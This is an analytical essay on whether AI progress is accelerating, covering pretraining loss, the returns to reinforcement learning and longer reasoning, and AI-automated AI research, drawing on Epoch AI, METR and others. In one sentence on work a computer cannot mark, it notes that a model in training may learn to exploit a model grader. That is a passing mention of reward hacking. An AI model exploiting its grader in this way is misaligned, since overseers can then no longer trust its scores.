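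Kaplan lists ways to alter a model's loss without harming the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) declines towards the end of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case: a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite log-perplexity, because it would give that letter zero probability, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. The paper also mentions training objectives other than predicting the next token. These examples concern developers who want their loss to look worse, but a change of method made for other reasons could also shift it.

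Anthropic also found its models' loss falling, on a different body of code, which makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI's result is an artefact. The objection about training on more code still applies to both companies.

### Why capability did not jump as well

If pretraining suddenly improved several times as fast, we would expect capability to show some of that gain. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in trend in early 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of about 0.76, the level Pachocki associates with groundbreaking mathematics. But its results in mathematics don't settle whether pretraining sped up, because such a model has also been through a great deal of RL.

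Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of how much a lower loss should raise a model's score. Neither model uses long reasoning, so they differ mostly in pretraining. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's scale. At that rate, the 0.141 fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, even if RL had contributed nothing further. The actual gain was 27 points, from 149 to 176.4.

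One pair of models is weak evidence of how much capability a given fall in loss produces, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's models only in their public configurations. Still, a gap of this size means either that the same fall in loss now produces less capability than it used to, or that the base models improved less than the fall in loss on OpenAI's code suggests. A better base model may also add less once RL has taught a model to reason, if the two improvements partly overlap.

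Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested another explanation on 5 December. Models also differ in how much they gain from using additional output tokens to write out more reasoning. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes, and both capability indices let models use output tokens flexibly. The balance between token use and base model quality has varied among OpenAI's models. On this view, better token use drove capability gains through 2024 and 2025, and better base models contributed more in 2026.

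This is a hypothesis from a note that had less review than METR's research reports. It fits the flat years well, but it fits 2026 only if gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up, keeping the total on its old trend. That could be a coincidence, or OpenAI may have moved researchers and chips from longer reasoning to pretraining.

There may also have been a modest acceleration that the indices can't yet detect. At about 15 points a year, the frontier would gain 11 points on the ECI between February and November. A 50% faster pace would add another 5 to 6 points, and Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro alone was about 6 points either way. A doubling of the pace should be visible by now, but there is no sign of one.

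### What data would settle it

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the 2026 models lay further along the same curve as GPT-4, OpenAI had simply started building bigger models again. If they lay below the curve, OpenAI had found better algorithms or data.

Release dates are a poor substitute for compute, partly because of the delay between training a model and releasing it. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, three months before it released Fable 5.2, which had a loss of 0.237. A developer that shortened this delay would seem to improve faster on a chart of release dates, even if its research had not sped up.

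Compute figures would still not settle the question, because nobody knows how low the loss on OpenAI's code can go. Pachocki counts this unknown floor among the difficulties with his measure. The Chinchilla scaling law shows how much the floor matters. The table uses the law's published exponents to estimate how much more effective compute it would take to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

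| Assumed floor | GPT-4's reducible loss | GPT-6.2 Astra's reducible loss | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.461 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.261 | 19 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.161 | 71 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.061 | about 3,100 times |

The exponents come from ordinary text and may be wrong for code, so these are illustrations. But they show that the same fall in loss could mean a slight improvement or an enormous one.

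The internal model shows that the floor cannot be higher than 0.732. GPT-4's reducible loss was therefore at least 0.178, and GPT-4.5 removed at most 19% of it. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, as outsiders commonly suppose, the Chinchilla law predicts a reduction of about 29%. The gap between 19% and 29% is the best hint in the data that something went wrong with OpenAI's pretraining, beyond a decision to spend the money on RL. It is only a hint, because a flatter scaling law, with the exponent of 0.063 that Lu uses in some charts, predicts about 14%, in which case GPT-4.5 could have performed as expected.

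Measurements on other text would separate the remaining explanations:

| Why OpenAI's loss fell in 2026 | Loss against training compute | Loss on other text |
|---|---|---|
| It resumed scaling after a delay | New models lie on the old curve, further along | Falls on prose and on other people's code |
| It found better algorithms or general data | New models lie below the old curve | Falls on prose and on other people's code |
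| It trained on more code | New models lie below the old curve | Falls on other people's code, much less on prose |
| Its training data resembled the test | New models lie below the old curve | Falls much less on code written after training |

OpenAI could easily run the tests in the last column, since it already has the models. Publishing the compute used for each model would reveal much more to competitors than the test results would.

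## Can gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning last?

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed from 2023 to the end of 2025, so most of its models' improvement from 2024 onwards came from reinforcement learning (RL) and inference compute. RL teaches a model habits that lead to right answers, such as checking its work and starting again after a mistake. Without those habits, a model gains little from longer reasoning.

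In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separates the gains due to better training from those due to longer reasoning by comparing Claude 3.6 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built on the same base. With the same number of tokens, 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better. Most of its improvement came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Those extra tokens raise the cost of every answer, so it matters a good deal whether future gains depend on longer reasoning.

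### The faster trend since 2024

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI capability had accelerated, using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, meaning a constant pace. The second used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, and the third was a line that could bend once. The other five allowed progress to keep speeding up: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

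Flexible curves can fit past data well even when they are wrong, so Epoch AI judged them on later data. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. It also removed results to see whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few of them.

The study found strong evidence of acceleration on the first three measures. Across all three, the pair of lines predicted best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. But on any single measure, several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study doesn't establish whether progress has settled at a new steady pace or is still accelerating.

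WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted. We would expect this pattern if RL mainly improves what developers train for. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

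The faster trend has continued. In November 2026, Epoch AI put it at 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Reasoning models could still have caused it, because the analysis fitted a line with a single bend. Such a line can't represent a sudden jump, so it tends to fit one by placing the bend too early.

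METR's time horizon has also grown faster. It doubled about every seven months from 2019, but about every four months among models released since 2024. METR measured it again in November 2026 on a new set of tasks, as reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer and more open-ended work, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

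That growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting failed human attempts lengthened them by 28% to 47%.

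Reliability has improved less clearly. When METR introduced the measure, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, Todd gives 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. By METR's formula, the model would therefore reach 95% success only on tasks that take a person about three minutes. With the same 14-hour horizon but a fivefold gap, it would reach 95% on tasks of nearly half an hour. METR has few tasks long enough to measure the 14-hour figure precisely, so part of the gap may be noise.

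### Why RL could grow so quickly

RL made up a tiny part of the training budget for the first reasoning models, so developers could increase it tenfold without much affecting the total. Those who argue that the gains from RL are one-off say developers can keep doing this only until RL compute catches up with pretraining compute. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and raises RL compute in tenfold steps.

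| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total for that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the step from 0.01 to 0.1 to illustrate the move from o1 to o3. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity (the row with RL compute of 1) by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it by November.

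Growth rates give a rough date for the end of the catch-up. Ord's figures suggest that RL compute grew about tenfold from o1 to o3 and tenfold again from o3 to GPT-5, or roughly 100-fold in the year after September 2024. If total training compute grew fivefold a year, RL's share of it grew 20-fold a year. If that share was 1% in September 2024, it would reach half in about 16 months, in January 2026. If it was 0.1%, it would reach half only nine months later.

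After that, RL compute can grow little faster than total compute. Performance rises roughly with the logarithm of RL compute, so if annual growth fell from 100-fold to fivefold, RL would contribute gains at 35% of its former pace. If growth in RL accounted for the whole difference between 14 and 6 ECI points a year, those 8 points would shrink to about 3, and the frontier would advance by about 9 points a year. That would be a clear slowdown, but progress would still be faster than before reasoning models.

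The supply of new AI chips, which grows about 2.5-fold a year, similarly limits longer reasoning. A developer that uses ten times as many tokens per answer must serve fewer customers, take chips from training, or use less computing power per token.

### What Ord's exchange rates imply

Ord estimated the returns to RL from charts OpenAI published with o1 of scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. In OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from 26% to 88%, which roughly matches that estimate.

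Increasing RL compute tenfold improves performance about as much as tripling the number of reasoning tokens. When RL was a small part of training, a company could raise its training costs by a tenth instead of tripling the cost of every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same gain requires 5.5 times the total training compute.

Ord's most pessimistic figure is that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Older research, some of it on board games, suggests that matching the resulting improvement would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. To convert inference compute into RL compute, Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases, from three to six. Small errors in this calculation change the result a lot. If RL needed one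 and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the required growth would fall from a millionfold to about 32,000-fold.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a plausible reason for such poor returns. In pretraining, a model can learn at most 16 bits of information from each token at first, and a few bits once training is well under way. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail grade provides at most one bit for an entire attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that the difference is more than ten-thousandfold for the same compute. But some bits are more useful than others, and learning whether a proof works may be worth more than learning which of two synonyms an author preferred.

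In the first version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. The November version allowed for one or two. Both versions rely mainly on curves from one company and barely discuss better RL methods, which could raise the return on each unit of compute, much as better algorithms have in pretraining.

### Has the slowdown arrived?

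The ECI shows no slowdown so far. The best score rose about 13 points a year from o1 in December 2024 (142) to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 (154), and about 14 points a year from then to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (166).

This is weaker evidence against the one-off argument than it looks. If the pace had dropped to 9 points a year in January 2026, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 162. A difference of 4 points is within the margin of error for a single model, and Epoch AI revises its scores. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's pretraining also began improving quickly in early 2026, which could have made up for slower gains from RL.

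Ord's forecast that most further gains would require far more reasoning tokens has held up less well. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from simulations, and a faster model may still use more compute per minute. Even so, a higher score in about half the time suggests that OpenAI can improve its models by means other than longer reasoning.

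### Progress at a fixed pretraining loss

Ivanov compared open-weight models with equally good pretraining, which is another way to see how much RL and inference can do by themselves. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so gains outside pretraining were about 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

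The early closed reasoning models improved between two and three times as fast as Ivanov's figure, with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI's scores rose by 18 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3 (20 points a year) and by 12 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet (17 points a year). Fast gains from RL that used little compute, followed by slower gains, would produce this pattern, but so would a difference between closed and open developers.

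The 52% estimate could be too high if pretraining stopped improving, because open-weight developers were still scaling up RL during the 18 months Ivanov's data cover and could train on answers from better closed models, which the leading companies can't do. The estimate could also be too low, because a company that could no longer improve its base models would move more money and staff into RL and inference. For this reason, Ivanov doubts the estimate would hold if developers agreed to cap log-perplexity. If it did, the cap would roughly halve the pace of progress.

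### Easy questions that more reasoning does not fix

Longer reasoning barely reduces some failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they had an 86% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right, four for each variant in a group.

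The team chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, a lower share than the best models got on the full set, but the people weren't asked to answer each question 16 times.

Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its score for 16 right answers from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on images. Repeated attempts don't help the best model much either. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right on one try and 97.9% right at least once in four tries.

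Newer models have nevertheless improved quickly, while writing less reasoning:

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | 16 right answers, all questions | 16 right answers, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 382 | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 204 | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4,665 | 49.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,951 | 73.7% | 62.4% |

Token counts are not comparable between companies, but within each company the newer model did better with fewer tokens. Better base models, better training on images or more RL could each explain this. The questions are too easy to test Ord's claim about the hardest reasoning, but the results show that reliability can rise without longer answers.

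### Work that a computer cannot mark

All the answers in *Humanity's First Exam* are easy to check, so a lack of automatic grading can't be the only thing limiting models, but it is still a serious obstacle for RL. A computer can grade thousands of attempts at a program overnight, but a business plan or a research article needs either a human reader, who is slow and expensive, or another model, which the model in training may learn to exploit.

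There is decent evidence that gains reach such work. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations, and found broad and rapid improvement. The Remote Labor Index uses human judges to measure how often AI completes real freelance projects, including architecture and animation, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* finds that the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than their predecessors. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much office work.

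Epoch AI has tried to make its tests more like real work by giving models tasks from its own staff's jobs. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an early attempt in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many stylistic and factual errors that the researcher would have preferred to start again. He gave a 5% chance that an AI would manage the task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

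A larger test in October 2026 used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and staff marked the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. According to Epoch AI, models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed in the more open-ended parts.

In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. The tasks come from a single employer, but the result shows a model can lead the ECI and still fall short on real work.

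Models still make many mistakes on long projects. The AA-Briefcase benchmark tests them on several weeks' worth of office work based on thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. It may still have done much of the work correctly on the other 97%. If each task had 20 independent criteria, a model that met each one 84% of the time would meet all 20 on 3% of tasks. At 95%, it would do so on 36%. Steady improvement could therefore have little visible effect for a long time before it has a large one.

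Models also perform worse on work inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's and Google's internal data with time horizons estimated from ECI scores. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact multiples are unreliable because Naam converted one measure into the other and the two sets of tasks differ. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict, which a constant conversion error can't explain. METR also found that models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

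RL and longer reasoning thus also bring gains in work that a computer can't mark, but those gains seem slower. A forecast that applies the ECI's rate of 14 points a year to all office work would probably be too optimistic.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful data would be scores for a single base model after different amounts of RL, with the number of reasoning tokens held fixed. OpenAI published curves for o1 and o3 that come close. The same curves for a 2026 model would show whether returns are still as poor as Ord estimated or whether better methods have raised them. Developers could also publish RL's share of their training compute. Another tenfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by only 1.9 if that share is still 10%, but by 5.5 if it is half.

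Without those figures, outsiders will have to wait for a slowdown to become visible in the trend. If the underlying pace fell to 9 ECI points a year in January 2026, the frontier will be about 10 points below the old trend by the end of 2027, a gap too large to be explained by measurement error. The comparison must also account for improvements in pretraining, because a series of better base models could hide a slowdown in RL. Ivanov's method would make that adjustment possible for closed models if their developers measured log-perplexity on the same text.

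The best test of progress on work that is hard to check would be to give old and new models the same tasks every few months, with graders who don't know which model produced which result. If scores rose as steadily as they do in mathematics and code, there would be much less reason to worry that RL helps only with work that is easy to check.

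## Can AI-run research offset diminishing returns?

AI research includes work that a computer can score, such as making training code run faster, and work that it can't, such as deciding which experiment to run. Models that became good at both could help build their successors. People who expect a slowdown think each improvement will take more research than the last. Optimists mostly agree, but they think AI will supply the extra research.

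Progress can continue even when ideas get much harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. The dispute about AI is over how much progress a doubling of effort brings, and how fast AI can increase that effort.

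### The growth condition

Suppose AI does all of a developer's research and the developer's supply of chips is fixed. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency also needs more research. On balance, it takes

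2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above one, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if *r* is below one, each takes longer. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.6 months, which corresponds to the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.6 months | 4.6 months | 4.6 months |
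| Fourth | 2.3 months | 4.6 months | 9.2 months |
| Seventh | 1.2 months | 4.6 months | 18 months |
| Tenth | 0.6 months | 4.6 months | 37 months |

With *r* at 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 22 months, though something else, such as the time experiments take, would stop the process first. With *r* at 0.75, efficiency keeps improving but ever more slowly. After one year, efficiency would have risen about tenfold with *r* at 1.5 and about fivefold with *r* at 0.75. Both figures are well within Epoch AI's range of twofold to 50-fold for the current yearly gain, so outsiders could not easily tell which case they were in.

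Nobody has a reliable value for *r*, because research effort is hard to measure. A sixfold gain is 2.6 doublings. If effort, counting both staff and the chips used for experiments, has been doubling every year, *r* is about 2.6. If it has been growing eightfold a year, *r* is about 0.9.

The calculation also assumes that AI researchers are all a developer needs. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of these steps, and *r* covers only the last. Suppose *r* is 1.5, but labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. With computing power fixed, doubling the labour raises total effort by only 41%, which cuts the loop's strength to 0.75. Each doubling of efficiency would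 then take 12% longer than the last, instead of 21% less time. But a better model may do better research as well as cost less to run. If every doubling of efficiency quadrupled the useful labour, the loop's strength would return to 1.5.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received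 access to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress on this index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

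The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. It also says an unusually slow earlier period is one reason the acceleration could be smaller than it looks. That would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) and has been catching up. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to whether the whole frontier is accelerating.

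Unreleased models also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

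*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that bears most directly on diminishing returns, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. It is also compatible with a loop strength below one, as in the table's right-hand column, where progress slows even though nothing blocks it.

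### How much of the research models do

Developers also publish figures on their own automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In a recurring test of how much models can speed up training code, the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Engineers have already heavily optimised the code for Anthropic's real training runs, so this result doesn't mean those runs became 52 times cheaper.

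Anthropic also tracks how much of its internal research Claude leads. Todd extrapolates from that data and expects Claude to be leading the research by mid-2027, which implies that people still lead most of it now.

OpenAI's figures show more clearly where models fall short. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

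Even a high completion rate speeds up a researcher less than one might expect. If a job consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks like these, and checking the agents' work took no time, agents that completed 46% of them would make the researcher about 1.9 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.3 for March. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect agents to complete, so the real speed-up is likely to be smaller. However, agents can also do work that nobody would otherwise have done.

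The hardest parts of a job limit how much AI can speed up the whole job. At OpenAI's October success rates, someone who spent half their time monitoring training runs and half writing serving code would work at most 2.1 times as fast with AI. If AI monitored runs perfectly, that limit would rise only to 2.7 times, while raising its success rate for serving code to 79% would raise the limit to 4.8 times.

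### Why sceptics doubt the loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, made the best-known sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress keeps getting harder and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

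Before METR published its assessment, Naam argued, among other things, that the data showed no runaway acceleration. A doubling of Anthropic's pace, if AI caused it, is evidence against the weakest versions of the loop. But it does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because a single large increase in research labour could double the pace even if the loop's strength were well below one.

**Experiments need compute.** An AI system can propose many training methods overnight, but the developer still has to train models to find out which ones work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much extra labour it would take to double Anthropic's pace despite this constraint. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

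Progress depends on both software and training compute, so if growth in compute hasn't accelerated, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and the growth rates used earlier (sixfold a year for software and 2.5-fold to fivefold for compute) give nearly the same range. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would need to have risen perhaps tenfold by now.

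Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. But a tenfold gain is a lot to expect from systems that METR says cannot yet make major contributions to the most important work on their own. The gain would have to be even larger if experiments matter more than Cotra assumes. If labour accounted for 30% of research effort instead of half, making software progress two to three times as fast would take 10 to 39 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

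Davidson draws the opposite conclusion. On the strictest view of the bottleneck, extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute speeds up too, and Davidson thinks a doubling driven mostly by labour rules that out. Compute could still become the limit later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. The doubling also doesn't show how much scale-dependent algorithms would slow progress. Davidson is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Even without a self-sustaining loop, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

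Anthropic's eightfold increase in code does not mean that its researchers became eight times as productive, because they also have to choose projects, interpret results and persuade colleagues. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) considered two explanations for the increase. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would have spent less time coding, so writing eight times as much code implies that AI made coding at least 23 times faster. Spending the freed time on other work would make them 2.75 times as productive overall. If code can largely replace the other work, researchers would have nearly doubled their coding time, and AI need only have made coding about four times faster.

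If we again assume that labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying productivity by 2.75 would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is closer to METR's figure for all developers than to its figure for Anthropic. The match may be a coincidence, because Kwa considered only coding agents and Anthropic has since introduced better models.

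**Developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up.** In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers could use AI on some tasks and not on others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had sped them up. The models were much weaker then. When METR followed up in February 2026, it thought AI was probably helping more, but it had only very weak evidence of how much, because cutting participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour had changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

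People can also work faster without producing much more value. In May, METR pointed out that people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. That month, METR also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for faults including its small sample and framing. Cotra's match between a tenfold requirement and a 12-fold self-report is therefore weak support.

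Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter standard. A productivity gain would count as fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. In April, Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had produced a gain that large.

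METR's main estimate avoids the problem of self-reports because it is based on how fast the models' scores improved. Its attribution of 80% to AI is more vulnerable to that problem, since the public can't see how much it depended on what staff reported.

### Measurement is getting harder

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published its update on public models. Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They are harder to measure partly because METR's earlier suite is saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that METR more often had to guess how long a person would take on the longest tasks. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests had also begun to saturate, which made the company less confident in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed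 of its research. METR likewise warns that the benchmarks behind its 1.9 estimate are increasingly saturated.

Longer tasks help only if evaluators can still assess the results. METR's update also included research tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Even in coding, automatic marking can overrate the results. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

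The ECI's lack of a natural unit also weakens claims of acceleration. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every other measure of AI capability has the same problem. If a developer's scores rose from 100 to 110 in one year and to 130 in the next, its pace would seem to have doubled. But if each point above 110 represented half as much real improvement as a point below it, the pace would not have changed.

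This objection applies less to the growth condition because that condition concerns efficiency. The compute needed to reach a fixed score has natural units, and halving it means the same thing at any level. Developers could calculate the compute needed for their own models without deciding what a point on the ECI is worth.

### What 2027 could show

The views make different predictions for the next year, provided that growth in compute stays roughly as it is.

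| Observation | The loop sustains itself | AI gives a one-off boost | AI has helped little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace, relative to before October 2025 | Climbs well past 2 | Stays near 2, then drifts down | Falls back towards 1 |
| Pace across all developers | Keeps climbing past 1.4 | Rises as others automate, then levels off | Stays at 1.4 or falls |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Halves in less and less time | Halves at a steady or slowing rate | Halves at about the old rate |
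| Trials that measure researchers' output | Gains grow with each model | Gains are large but stop growing | Gains are small despite high self-reports |

A strong feedback loop would be visible quickly. If AI did all the research and *r* were 1.5, the pace of software progress would double in about 11 months, which should lift Anthropic's overall pace above the top of METR's current interval. If *r* were 1.1, the pace would rise by only about a fifth in a year, and no one could distinguish that from a one-off boost using existing indexes.

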